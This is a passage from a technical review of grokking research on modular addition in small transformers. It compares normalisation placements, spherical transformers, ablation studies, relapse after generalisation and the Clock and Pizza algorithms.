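Singh and colleagues suggest that, without normalisation, the MLP uses the length of its input as a shortcut for fitting the training data. To test this, they trained a transformer without normalisation and calculated a second training loss at every step. For this calculation only, they divided each MLP input by its own length:

ordinary: MLP(y₃)

scale removed: MLP(y₃ / ‖y₃‖)

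Singh and colleagues also measured the loss with scale removed, but did not train on it. This loss was far higher than the ordinary training loss while the network was memorising, and fell when the network began to generalise. They conclude that the network depended more on the length of its vectors when it was memorising than when it was generalising.

This measurement cannot show what the network used length for. If every training example produced a vector of length 10, length could not help to store individual answers, because it would be the same for every example. But dividing each vector by 10 would still shrink the MLP's output, and the loss would probably rise. Rescaling every vector to the average length would be a better test, because it would remove the differences between examples while keeping the overall scale. The later fall in the loss is also ambiguous, since weight decay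 may by then have brought the vectors closer to length one.

Length may not be able to store an answer in this network. The equations that Singh and colleagues give for the MLP contain no bias terms, so a longer y₃ would only scale up the logits, making the network more confident without changing its answers. If the code does include biases, length could also help the MLP to distinguish examples.

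The training experiments are better evidence that scale matters, because they change what the network can use while it learns. Networks with a normalised MLP input could not use the input's length at any point in training, and they generalised first. This supports the claim that the scale of the MLP input delays generalisation, whether the network uses it to store answers or only to increase its confidence.

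### How scale reaches the MLP through the values

The results for normalised values fit this account. At the equals sign, the vector entering attention is the same for every pair (a, b), since it encodes only the symbol and its position. All the information about a and b therefore reaches the MLP through the values. The attention output is proportional to these values, so a number with a longer embedding contributes more to the MLP's input.

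Normalising the values' inputs gives every number's vector the same length at that point. The MLP inputs can still differ in length, because the sum of two equally long vectors can have any length from zero to twice theirs, depending on their directions. Normalising directly before the MLP removes this remaining variation.

The measurements follow the same order. During memorisation, the loss with scale removed rose in the network without normalisation but not in the network with normalised values. With normalised values, it also did not fall as sharply as in the network with a normalised MLP input, which generalised sooner.

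Scale still has an effect in all of these networks because the vector y₃ also goes straight to the readout, and Singh and colleagues did not normalise it there. Howe's transformer also lacks normalisation before the readout. In some runs, Howe added a loss that pulls together the internal vectors of pairs with the same answer. Only two of five such runs generalised with layer normalisation. When Howe also held the total weight norm fixed, all five generalised, with a median of 1,850 epochs. Fixing the norm of the readout alone had a similar effect.

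Truong and colleagues likewise found that in a normalised network, the scale that matters is the readout's. Their attention model had a final layer normalisation just before the readout, so the readout's size still set the size of the logits. They trained the model on different amounts of data and compared the weight norms at which it generalised. The standard deviation of the total norm was 15 to 17% of its mean, compared with only 3 to 5% for the readout's norm.

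### Attention entropy

Singh and colleagues have a different explanation for why normalising queries and keys hurts. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention. For attention weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ on the three positions,

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + a₃ ln a₃)

Entropy is 1.10 when each position gets one third, 0.69 when two positions get half each, and zero when one position gets everything.

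Normalisation can lower the entropy by making the vectors longer. A normalised vector of 128 numbers has a length of about 11.3 before the learned scale takes effect. If the original vectors had length 1, each query and each key would become 11.3 times as long, and their match score, which is a product of the two, would become 128 times as large. If the three positions originally had match scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the head would give each about a third of its attention. After normalisation, the scores would be 0, 1.28 and 2.56, the attention weights would be 6%, 21% and 74%, and the entropy would be 0.71.

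Attention did have lower entropy when Singh and colleagues normalised the queries and keys. They argue that lower entropy hinders the Fourier solution, which has to combine information from both a and b. A head that attends almost entirely to one of the numbers passes on too little about the other.

Low entropy may not be the whole explanation. The transformer has four heads, so one could attend to *a* and another to *b*, and together they would supply both numbers. The network could also make its attention more even by shrinking the weights that produce the queries and keys. Finally, the variant with all attention inputs normalised generalised slightly before the network without normalisation, so normalising the values as well was enough to offset any harm from normalising the queries and keys.

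Entropy also doesn't show which positions receive the attention. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that, for a one-layer transformer on a structured prediction task, perfect generalisation requires attention to concentrate on the informative positions. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' claim, although the two sound like opposites. In modular addition the informative positions are a and b, and a head that divides its attention equally between them has an entropy of 0.69. A head that divides its attention equally between a and the equals sign has the same entropy but receives nothing from b. All ten of Yildirim's normalised transformers with uniform attention generalised on this task without a long plateau, so very even attention is not a problem here either.

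### Periodic embeddings in every variant that generalised

To see whether the variants had learned the same kind of solution, Singh and colleagues measured how periodic their embeddings were. They call the measure Fourier mode concentration and calculate it as follows:

1. Take the embedding table, which has one row of 128 numbers for each of the 113 input numbers, and leave out the equals sign.
2. Apply a Fourier transform down each column. This gives the strength of every frequency in each of the 128 columns.
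3. Average the strengths for each frequency, and calculate how much these averages vary between frequencies.
4. Divide by how much the strengths vary between columns within the same frequency.

For example, a noisy table with three frequencies and two columns might have strengths of (3, 5), (4, 2) and (5, 3), which give averages of 4, 3 and 4 and a ratio of about 0.2. With strengths of (9, 11), (1, 1) and (1, 1), one frequency clearly dominates and the ratio is 54. Singh and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 or more as a sign of clear periodic structure.

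All four main variants ended with periodic embeddings. The ratio passed 1 first with a normalised MLP input, then with everything normalised, then with normalised attention inputs, and last without normalisation. The variants generalised in the same order.

However, the measure covers only the embedding table, and networks can combine periodic embeddings in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. Two variants with equally high concentration could still use different algorithms in their later layers.

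### Compressible features

Singh and colleagues also looked for a sign of generalisation that does not depend on knowing the Fourier solution. Their main measure was the effective rank of the vectors entering the readout, which they also used against the lazy-to-rich account. The lower the rank, the more compressible the features. If pᵢ is the share of the total strength in direction i, then

effective rank = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

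Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. If one direction has 91% of the strength and nine others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.6.

The networks with a normalised MLP input compressed their features first, followed by those with everything normalised. The variant with normalised attention inputs did not reach a lower effective rank than the network without normalisation, but it came within 10% of its own minimum slightly sooner. Stronger weight decay also made networks without normalisation compress and generalise earlier. A second measure, based on how quickly the strengths fall from largest to smallest, gave the same order. For this measure, Singh and colleagues used the minimum over five seeds instead of the average, to remove sudden spikes in some runs.

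They suggest that compressibility could track progress towards generalisation in other settings too. But the link may depend on which part of the network one measures. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding table rather than of the vectors entering the readout. On addition modulo 59, 87% of the eventual fall in rank had already happened when a transformer without layer normalisation generalised, compared with 25% for the same transformer with layer normalisation.

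If the rank starts at 50 and ends at 10, these shares correspond to ranks of about 15 and 40 at generalisation. A normalised network can therefore get new examples right while its embeddings are still far from their final, compressed form. The exact shares are uncertain because the experiment used few seeds.

Truong also tested whether insensitivity to vector length explains the late compression. Truong decided beforehand that the explanation could hold only if a network that rescales just its embeddings completed less than 40% of the compression by the time it generalised. That network completed 90%, much like the network without normalisation, so Truong rejected the explanation. Removing length in one place can therefore fail to reproduce the effect of full layer normalisation. This does not contradict Singh and colleagues' RMSNorm result, which concerned the delay itself and used rescaling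 at other points in the network.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Singh and colleagues changed only the position of layer normalisation, so their experiments show that its position affects the delay at a fixed learning rate and weight decay. They do not report retuning either setting for any variant. This matters because normalisation changes how far each training step moves the network, even at the same learning rate.

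Consider weights whose overall size has no effect on the output, as when layer normalisation immediately cancels it. If these weights double in size, the same change to the output requires twice as large a change to the weights, so the gradient is half as large. A plain gradient descent step is then half as long on weights twice as long, which makes the relative change a quarter of what it was. With Adam, the step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the relative change halves. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, accordingly define the effective learning rate as

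η / ‖θ‖² for gradient descent

η / ‖θ‖ for Adam

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm. They found that raising the effective learning rate could trigger grokking at any point in training.

Without normalisation the relationship runs the other way. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that larger weights make an unnormalised network more sensitive to further changes in its weights, but make a normalised one less sensitive. Weight decay therefore has a different role in the two networks. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, explain that when the size of the weights has no effect on the output, weight decay acts mainly by controlling how fast they change direction. For AdamW, they predict that the weights eventually turn at a steady rate per step of

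√(2ηλ(1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁))

where λ is the weight decay and β₁ is the optimiser's averaging constant. With Singh and colleagues' settings and β₁ = 0.9, this comes to about 0.6 degrees per step. The derivation assumes noisy gradients from small batches, and Singh and colleagues trained on all the data at once, so the figure is only a rough guide.

After a normalised network has memorised the training data, weight decay shrinks its weights, so each step becomes larger relative to them. This could help the network leave the memorised solution sooner. The effect is only partial in Singh and colleagues' variants, because some of the scale still reaches the readout directly. Their results do show that step size matters, since raising either the learning rate or the weight decay made the transformer without normalisation generalise sooner. They did not test whether that transformer, at its best settings,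 would generalise as soon as the variant that normalises the MLP input.

Different step sizes could explain a general speed-up more easily than they could explain why normalising values and normalising queries and keys have opposite effects. They might still explain this contrast, because each placement changes the effective step sizes of different weights. Tuning also considerably changed the gap between a transformer and an MLP in Manir and Rupa's comparison. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each placement would show how much of the ranking is due to position alone.

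## Whether a spherical transformer is faster because it fits the task

Layer normalisation only partly stops a network from using the length of its vectors. Its learned scale can make a vector long again, and in Singh and colleagues' transformers one path to the readout bypassed the normalisation. Yildirim removed length as a variable throughout a transformer, which then generalised up to 22 times sooner. He attributes the speedup to the architecture fitting the task, since the Fourier solution works with angles and a network that can use only the directions of its vectors should find it easily.

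But fixing the length of every vector also limits the size of the logits, which could help on any task where unchecked growth in scale slows learning. Yildirim's main evidence for task fit is that the same change stopped the network from generalising at all on a second task, S5 composition.

### Removing length from the whole network

Yildirim's projection divides a vector by its own length:

P(x) = x / ‖x‖

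Both (3, 4) and (30, 40), for example, become (0.6, 0.8). He applies the projection before each component and after each addition to the residual stream:

u = P(x)

v = P(u + Attention(u))

y = P(v + MLP(v))

The readout also ignores length. If w_c is the readout's vector for answer c, then

logit for c = 10 · P(y) · P(w_c)

The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Each logit is 10 times this cosine, so it lies between −10 and 10. This range still allows a confident answer. If the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 112, the right answer gets a probability of 99.5%. But the logits cannot keep growing, and softmax collapse begins with such growth.

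The setup was otherwise standard, with a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. Every run generalised, and the table shows the mean epoch, over ten seeds, at which held-out accuracy rose.

| Transformer | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, weight decay 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm, weight decay 1 | 51,240 | 7,300 |
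| Spherical, weight decay 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Spherical, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Spherical, no weight decay, Fourier start | 2,100 | 711 |

Yildirim reports that training and held-out accuracy rose together in the spherical transformers, with no separate memorising phase. These networks still learned a Fourier solution. When he kept only the five strongest frequencies in the logits, accuracy stayed above 99%.

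The spherical transformer's advantage depends on the learning rate. Without weight decay, it was 22 times faster than the transformer with layer normalisation at the lower rate and 9.5 times faster at the higher one. Raising the learning rate sixfold made the transformer with layer normalisation about seven times faster, close to the sixfold gain the delay law predicts. Yildirim tried only these two rates on addition, so the gap between the architectures at their best settings is unknown. Some of the comparisons also differ in weight decay. With the same weight decay as the baseline, the spherical transformer was five times faster at the higher rate.

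For the "Fourier start", Yildirim set ten of the 128 embedding dimensions to cosines and sines at five useful frequencies before training. This gave the network part of the solution but shortened training by only 13 to 15%.

The results for multiplication modulo 113 were similar. Apart from zero, this task has the same structure as addition, because every nonzero number is a power of 3 and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. The same is true modulo 7, where 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, or 1. The transformer with layer normalisation first exceeded 95% held-out accuracy after a mean of 28,220 epochs, and the spherical one without weight decay after 2,200. Yildirim normalised the readout weights in both, so those weights cannot explain the difference. However, the logits in the transformer with layer normalisation could still grow through the length of the internal vector.

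### Uniform attention

Yildirim's second change removes a different freedom. He replaced all the match scores between queries (Q) and keys (K) with zero, so that

softmax(QKᵀ / √32) becomes softmax(0, 0, 0) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Each head then passes on a plain average of the three positions. This is enough for modular addition, since Huang and Li's construction uses only the sum of its inputs.

With uniform attention, all ten transformers with layer normalisation reached 100% held-out accuracy, and Yildirim reports none of the usual delay before generalising. The spherical transformer also reached 100% in every run without weight decay, but in only six of ten runs with weight decay. Yildirim gives peak accuracies and example curves for these runs but no generalisation times. He also changed one of AdamW's averaging constants, so attention was not the only difference from his earlier runs.

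Hampton and colleagues measured how soon a transformer without layer normalisation generalised. With learned attention, two of ten runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. With uniform attention, all ten did, at a mean of 4,880 epochs. Even if the other eight runs with learned attention had generalised at epoch 50,000, uniform attention would have been ten times faster. In a spherical transformer, uniform attention made almost no difference, with means of 680 and 720 epochs.

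Part of the gain probably comes from symmetry. Without normalisation, uniform attention adds the vectors for a and b, so the network ignores their order, as Manir and Rupa's MLP does. A random 30% of the addition table then covers about 51% of it, because each example also gives the answer for the swapped pair. Ignoring order clearly fits the task, since a + b = b + a.

Symmetry is a weaker explanation for Yildirim's own results. On S5 composition, where order matters, his transformers with layer normalisation and uniform attention reached a mean peak accuracy of 99.1%. Only about 6% of S5 pairs give the same result in either order, so a network that ignored order could get at most 53% of the table right. His transformers must therefore have retained information about order, even though uniform attention averages over positions. This is probably because layer normalisation rescales each number's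 vector after the network has added its position, so the same number can contribute differently in first and second place.

### The argument from S5

S5 contains 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to compose, and Yildirim trained on 4,320 of them. None of his architectures generalised within 100,000 epochs at the learning rates he had used for addition, so he raised the rate to 0.001. Eight of the ten runs with layer normalisation then generalised, after a mean of 39,900 epochs, and so did eight of the ten with RMSNorm. None of the 20 spherical runs generalised, with or without weight decay. They fitted the training pairs perfectly, but their held-out accuracy stayed near chance.

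Yildirim argues that the projection's benefit must depend on the task, because if it merely made training more stable, it should also help on S5, where it prevented generalisation. On this view, the projection helps with addition because addition has a solution built on circles, which suits vectors of fixed length, whereas networks solve S5 differently.

Other work supports the claim that the solutions differ, although researchers disagree about the details. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that networks with one hidden layer use cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as the set of 24 that move the fifth object to third place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) instead describes an S5 network that learned a small number of irreducible representations. These turn each rearrangement into a matrix, so that two rearrangements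 can be combined by multiplying their matrices.

Neither account explains why fixed lengths would be a problem. One irreducible representation of S5 uses 4×4 matrices. Written as vectors of 16 numbers, all 120 matrices have the same length, so dividing by length loses no information. The right answer's matrix has a cosine of 1 with itself and at most 0.5 with any other answer's matrix. With Yildirim's scale of 10, the right answer would get a probability of about 93%. His final vector and readout can therefore express an S5 solution. If the projection is a poor fit, the cause must be how the earlier layers compute the product or how training finds the solution.

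Yildirim says he does not claim that the sphere and S5 are fundamentally incompatible. But he later describes the task as fundamentally incompatible with simple constraints on vector norms, after a second kind of normalisation also failed. The second kind makes the absolute values in each vector add up to one, so the vectors lie on a pointed shape instead of a sphere. Its failure could mean that S5 needs a different geometry, or equally that networks with tightly limited vectors are hard to train on S5, whatever the shape.

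The S5 result may also depend on the settings. Yildirim tested S5 at one learning rate, one logit scale and one amount of data. He chose the learning rate because the earlier ones were too slow, not because it suited the spherical transformer. When data was this scarce, small changes in the amount greatly affected Power and colleagues' S5 runs, so a modest handicap could delay generalisation until after training ended in every run. The S5 result shows that the projection does not speed up every task at these settings, but not why.

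### Separating the changes

Yildirim's spherical transformer differs from an ordinary one in several ways at once. Hampton and colleagues separated them in a study of 960 runs, 160 of which formed a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 design on addition modulo 113. They switched four features on or off in every combination:

- projection of the residual stream to length one
- normalisation of the readout weights
- a logit scale of 10 instead of 1
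- weight decay of 1 instead of 0

Each of the 16 combinations was run with ten seeds, at a learning rate of 0.0006 and without Fourier initialisation. A run counted as generalising once its held-out accuracy exceeded 95%.

Many runs never generalised, so Hampton and colleagues report one average for the successful runs and a second that counts each failure as 50,000 epochs. Both averages make an unreliable network look faster than it is. For example, with weight decay as the only feature switched on, two of the ten runs generalised, at a mean of 44,100 epochs, so the second average is (2 × 44,100 + 8 × 50,000) / 10, or 48,820.

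The table gives the number of successes out of ten and the mean epoch for successful runs.

| Readout weights normalised | Logit scale | Weight decay | Without projection | With projection | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| No | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9; 911 | – |
| Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10; 1,240 | – |
| No | 1 | 1 | 2; 44,100 | 10; 4,500 | 9.8 |
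| No | 10 | 1 | 10; 21,900 | 10; 2,760 | 7.9 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 10; 24,680 | 10; 660 | 37.4 |
| Yes | 10 | 1 | 10; 9,420 | 10; 820 | 11.5 |

The last four rows are the matched comparisons, in which the networks differ only in whether they have the projection. Networks with the projection generalised 8 to 37 times sooner. The 9.8-fold difference is the least certain, because one group had two successful runs and the other had ten.

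Projection was not sufficient by itself, since all 20 projected runs with neither normalised readout weights nor weight decay failed to generalise. It was also not necessary, since 32 of the 40 unprojected runs with weight decay generalised. Without projection, normalising the readout weights and raising the logit scale cut the time to generalise from at least 44,100 epochs to 9,420.

No run generalised in six of the 16 combinations. These are exactly the combinations in which nothing limits the logits, because there is no weight decay and either the internal vectors or the readout weights can grow freely. In each of the other ten, at least some runs generalised. Hampton and colleagues did not test for softmax collapse directly, but this pattern would be expected if uncontrolled logits were the obstacle. Task fit cannot explain it, since the task was the same throughout.

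Some of the differences between projected networks are less reliable. Yildirim found that weight decay slowed the spherical transformer from 820 to 1,560 epochs at this learning rate, and suggests that it had raised the effective learning rate too far. But in the factorial study, a network with the same four features was faster with weight decay (820 epochs) than without it (1,240).

The two studies also used different baselines. Yildirim's included layer normalisation and generalised in all ten runs at this learning rate, after a mean of 7,800 epochs. Hampton and colleagues' baseline had no normalisation and generalised in only two. Ordinary layer normalisation may therefore provide some of the improvement over that baseline.

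### Geometry or output scale

The matched comparisons show that projection speeds up training but do not establish why. Projection lets vectors differ only in direction, as the task-fit explanation requires, but it also changes the size of the vector entering the readout. Hampton and colleagues say their design cannot separate these effects.

Their test of different logit scales partly answers this question. They changed only the logit scale, the number that multiplies the cosines, and kept the projection, the normalised readout weights and the weight decay.

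| Logit scale | Runs that generalised | Mean epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1,280 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 660 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 580 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 640 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 820 |
| 20 | 10 of 10 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 5,480 |
| 100 | 9 of 10 | 7,422 |

A large scale removed most of the advantage, even though the vectors lie on the same sphere in every row. At a scale of 1, the network can never become confident, because even a cosine of 1 for the right answer and −1 for all the others would give the right answer a probability of only 6%. The loss therefore stays high and keeps changing the weights long after the network gets every training pair right. At a scale of 100, the loss can fall almost to zero while the network is still memorising. Limited confidence is a plausible reason for much of the speed-up, and it isn't specific to circles.

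A comparison of different kinds of normalisation has the same ambiguity. With a Fourier start, normalised readout weights, a scale of 10 and no weight decay, all ten runs with the projection generalised, while none did with layer normalisation, RMSNorm or no normalisation. But layer-normalised vectors start out about 11 times as long as projected ones, so the logits could be more than ten times as large. The projected network also slowed down when its logits were in that range.

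A gentler form of length control helped on other tasks and networks. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, left vectors free to change length but added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (λ / d) · (‖h‖ − √d)²

where h is an internal vector of d numbers and λ sets the strength. The penalty pulls each vector towards a length of √d without forcing it there. On addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs for training, it cut the time to generalise from 15,540 epochs to 2,460 in an MLP, compared with strong weight decay. In a transformer the gain was much smaller, from 8,000 epochs to 5,200.

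On ordinary three-digit addition, the penalty reduced a larger transformer's training time from 22,500 steps to 9,800, averaged over three seeds. This suggests that controlling length helps beyond modular arithmetic. The two tasks are related, though, because each digit of the answer is a sum modulo 10 with a possible carry.

Hampton and colleagues tried a similar penalty with a target length of 1, at eight strengths, and none of their 80 runs generalised. They also applied the penalty at different places in the network and used a different readout, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they show that a pull towards a sphere is not enough alone, and that the sphere's radius or the penalty's place in the network may matter.

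Another possible explanation is that projection compresses the network's features. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) found that the number of dimensions in use always fell before networks generalised. Hampton and colleagues, however, found that the spherical transformer's embeddings used about 80 effective dimensions after 50,000 epochs, slightly more than at the start, and all ten runs had generalised. The ordinary transformer's embeddings used about 23, and two of ten runs had generalised. Fast generalisation evidently does not require compressed embeddings, though Kazanskii measured vectors further along in the network, and those could still have come to use fewer dimensions in the spherical transformer.

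### Failures on closely related tasks

If the spherical transformer is fast because it suits cyclic arithmetic, it should also handle other cyclic tasks. Hampton and colleagues tested this using the full configuration, with projection, normalised readout weights, a scale of 10, a Fourier start and no weight decay.

| Task | Runs that generalised | Mean epoch | Mean best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
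| Addition modulo 113 | 10 of 10 | 720 | 99.7% |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 10 of 10 | 1,080 | 99.6% |
| Addition modulo 97 | 10 of 10 | 2,400 | 99.4% |
| Subtraction modulo 113 | 1 of 10 | 7,200 | 66.4% |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0 of 10 | – | 30.0% |

The two failures are hard to explain by task fit because both tasks are so similar to the original addition task. Subtraction uses the same circles but reverses the second angle, and addition modulo 59 applies the same rule to a circle with fewer points.

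Hampton and colleagues reused five Fourier frequencies from modulus 113 for every task, and they suggest testing other frequencies at modulus 59. The choice of frequencies may not explain the result at modulus 59. If their code scales the angles to the new modulus, frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52 become equivalent to 24, 18, 17 and 7, so the network still starts with five distinct and valid frequencies. At modulus 113, five random sets of frequencies worked about as well as the original set.

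A shortage of data is at least as likely an explanation. Training on 30% of the table gives 3,830 examples at modulus 113 but only about 1,040 at modulus 59, and Mohamadi and colleagues' bound suggests that a smaller modulus requires a larger share of the table. The 30.0% accuracy matches the share of held-out pairs whose mirror image is in the training set, as in Manir and Rupa's reference run, so the networks had probably learned only that order does not matter.

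Hampton and colleagues did not train ordinary transformers on these tasks, so it is unclear whether projection caused either failure. Subtraction is also harder for other transformers. In Howe's experiments modulo 97, a plain transformer generalised on subtraction in three of five runs within 50,000 epochs.

In the depth experiments, which did include an ordinary transformer, the spherical one was often less reliable. On addition modulo 113, the spherical transformer generalised in all ten runs with one layer, nine runs with two layers, three runs with three layers and two runs with four. It generalised in all ten runs again with six layers, then declined, and no run succeeded with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. At least eight of ten ordinary transformers generalised at every depth from two layers upwards. However, only the ordinary transformers had weight decay, so projection may not be the cause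 of the difference.

These depth results also weaken the argument from S5. Deep spherical transformers failed on modular addition, which the architecture supposedly fits. So a model can fail to generalise because its architecture and training settings combine poorly, even when its geometry suits the task.

### Reaching 95% and staying there

Most of these comparisons record the first time a network exceeds 95% held-out accuracy, and many runs stop soon afterwards. To see whether accuracy lasted, Hampton and colleagues trained another 100 networks for the full 50,000 epochs. They used five training sets, five seeds for each, and one or two layers.

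With one layer, the spherical transformer was faster and more reliable. All 25 runs generalised, at a mean of 768 epochs. One later fell to 95% or below, but all 25 ended above 95%. Only eight of the 25 ordinary transformers generalised, at a mean of 37,350 epochs. None of those eight fell back, though they had much less time left to do so. The spherical transformer was faster on average for each of the five training sets, so its advantage did not depend on one lucky choice of examples.

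With two layers, every run generalised at some point, after a mean of 1,608 epochs for the spherical transformer and 18,368 for the ordinary one. But 20 spherical runs finished above 95% accuracy, compared with 23 ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Seven spherical runs and 22 ordinary runs fell back to 95% or below after generalising, though Hampton and colleagues decided to analyse these relapses only after seeing the final accuracies.

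The two architectures also relapsed differently. In 19 of the 22 ordinary runs that relapsed, training accuracy also fell to 95% or below at some point after the network had generalised, which suggests that training was temporarily disrupted. In six of the seven spherical runs that relapsed, only held-out accuracy fell. The five spherical networks that finished with held-out accuracy below 95% still got every training pair right, so they had moved from a solution that generalised to one that did not.

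Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi examined the first kind of relapse more closely in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026). They trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with AdamW and with Muon, an optimiser that makes large steps even when gradients are tiny. The models lost held-out accuracy after generalising in all nine Muon settings and in four of the seven AdamW settings that had generalised.

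In each of five transformers without normalisation, the failure happened in a single training step, which left held-out accuracy between 1% and 66%. Restoring only the readout from one step earlier raised accuracy to between 91% and 100%. The features still contained the answer, but the readout had stopped using them correctly. Calculating the cross-entropy loss more precisely from step 6,000 onwards prevented these failures in all five transformers up to step 100,000.

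Janati and colleagues also tested a transformer that rescales its vectors to a fixed length with no learned scale, much like Yildirim's projection. All four new runs lost accuracy after generalising, even with the more precise loss, this time because of the embeddings. Fixing the length of the vectors can therefore speed up generalisation without making it last.

### Adding the task's structure directly

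A spherical transformer contains no information about addition unless the experimenter adds a Fourier start. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested task fit more directly by keeping the architecture fixed and changing how the network groups its examples. The network was a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97.

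Howe added a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · grouping loss

The grouping loss falls as each training pair's internal vector points in a direction closer to those of its partners and further from those of other pairs. Howe chose the partners in three ways. In the version with the correct structure, partners have the same sum, so (5, 4) goes with (6, 3) because both add up to 9. In the version with a wrong but related structure, partners have the same difference, so (5, 4) goes with (6, 5). In the third version, Howe assigned partners at random. A companion paper by Howe added two more groupings.

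| Partners | Runs that generalised | Typical timing relative to no grouping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times faster at the highest λ, slower at lower λ |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | About 25% slower |
| Numbers in the same bands of ten | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random | 0 of 20 | – |
| Swapped pairs, such as (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |

These results support the idea that task fit depends partly on features. Same-sum and same-difference groups both need periodic features, which the Fourier solution also uses. Grouping by bands of ten, such as 20 to 29, was almost as harmful as random grouping. A network can learn this regular pattern, but periodic features do not express it well. Swapped pairs teach the network that order does not matter, without giving it any answers.

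The experiments give weaker support to Howe's claim that the delay is the time a network takes to form the right structure. All ten ordinary runs generalised, so adding the correct structure made the network less reliable. If missing structure were the only obstacle, adding it should have consistently shortened the delay. The random grouping is also a demanding control, because it rewards the network for memorising arbitrary groups. The network's failure to generalise with that grouping shows that a conflicting goal can block generalisation, but it doesn't show what normally causes the delay.

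One reason for the failures was that the grouping loss raised the total weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe imposed the changing norms from the same-sum runs on ordinary training, and none of those 15 runs generalised. When Howe kept the same-sum grouping but held the norm at 45, all ten runs generalised, typically 8.6 times faster than with ordinary training.

The companion paper shows that the speed came from the norm. At the best norm, about 45, ordinary training was just as fast as training with the same-sum grouping. When the norm was too high, each further increase of 10 made training about 31 times slower without the grouping, but only 1.22 times slower with it. These estimates rest on three seeds for each norm. They suggest that the right structure makes a network less sensitive to a badly chosen scale, but that a well-chosen scale is enough to make it fast.

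The grouping was also most useful early in training. When Howe applied the same-sum grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, typically 2.7 times faster than without it. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 made generalisation 2.1 times faster. Applying it throughout training was worse than either, probably because the norm continued to grow.

Howe concludes that geometry without the right content was never sufficient in these experiments, because the random grouping used the same kind of loss and always failed. This conclusion does not carry over to the spherical transformer. Howe's loss compares directions only inside the grouping term and leaves the residual stream free to grow, whereas Yildirim's projection fixes the length of the vectors that the network computes with. Hampton and colleagues trained ten projected transformers with normalised readout weights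 and a scale of 10, without a Fourier start and so with no information about addition. All ten generalised, at a mean of 1,240 epochs.

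## Whether different architectures learn different algorithms for modular addition

A transformer's architecture can clearly affect when it generalises on modular addition, but it is less clear whether the architecture also affects what it learns. Singh and colleagues found periodic embeddings under every placement of layer normalisation they compared, and Yildirim's spherical networks also relied on a few frequencies. But researchers have described two algorithms for combining periodic embeddings, the Clock and the Pizza, and they disagree about whether some trained networks learn one and some the other.

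### Multiplying and averaging on a circle

Both algorithms start from Fourier features, which place each number on a circle. At frequency k, a becomes the vector (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b becomes (cos(wb), sin(wb)), where w = 2πk/p.

The Clock is the solution that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, then compares the result with each candidate answer c:

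Clock score for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The network has to multiply two values that both depend on the input. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it passes on by weights that it also computes from the input.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in transformers with fixed attention, which can only add the two vectors together. It has three steps:

1. Average the two vectors. The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)), so its direction gives half of the required angle.
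2. Double the angle using absolute values. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos(2t). A ReLU layer can compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
3. Compare the result with each candidate c, as in the Clock.

Pizza score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

A clock face shows why the absolute values help. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4, since 7 + 9 is 16, or 4 o'clock. Absolute values treat opposite directions alike, so the network gets 4 both times. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the area closer to that line than to any other sum's line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

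The extra factor in the Pizza score is the length of the midpoint vector. This length is zero when two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock face, because their midpoint is the centre. The network therefore cannot distinguish 1 and 7 from 2 and 8, even though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

Zhong and colleagues prove that this factor appears in any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike. A network that simply adds the two vectors therefore cannot avoid it, however it processes the sum afterwards, so they identify a Pizza by the pattern in its logits, not by the exact circuit that produces them.

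### How several circles cover the weak pairs

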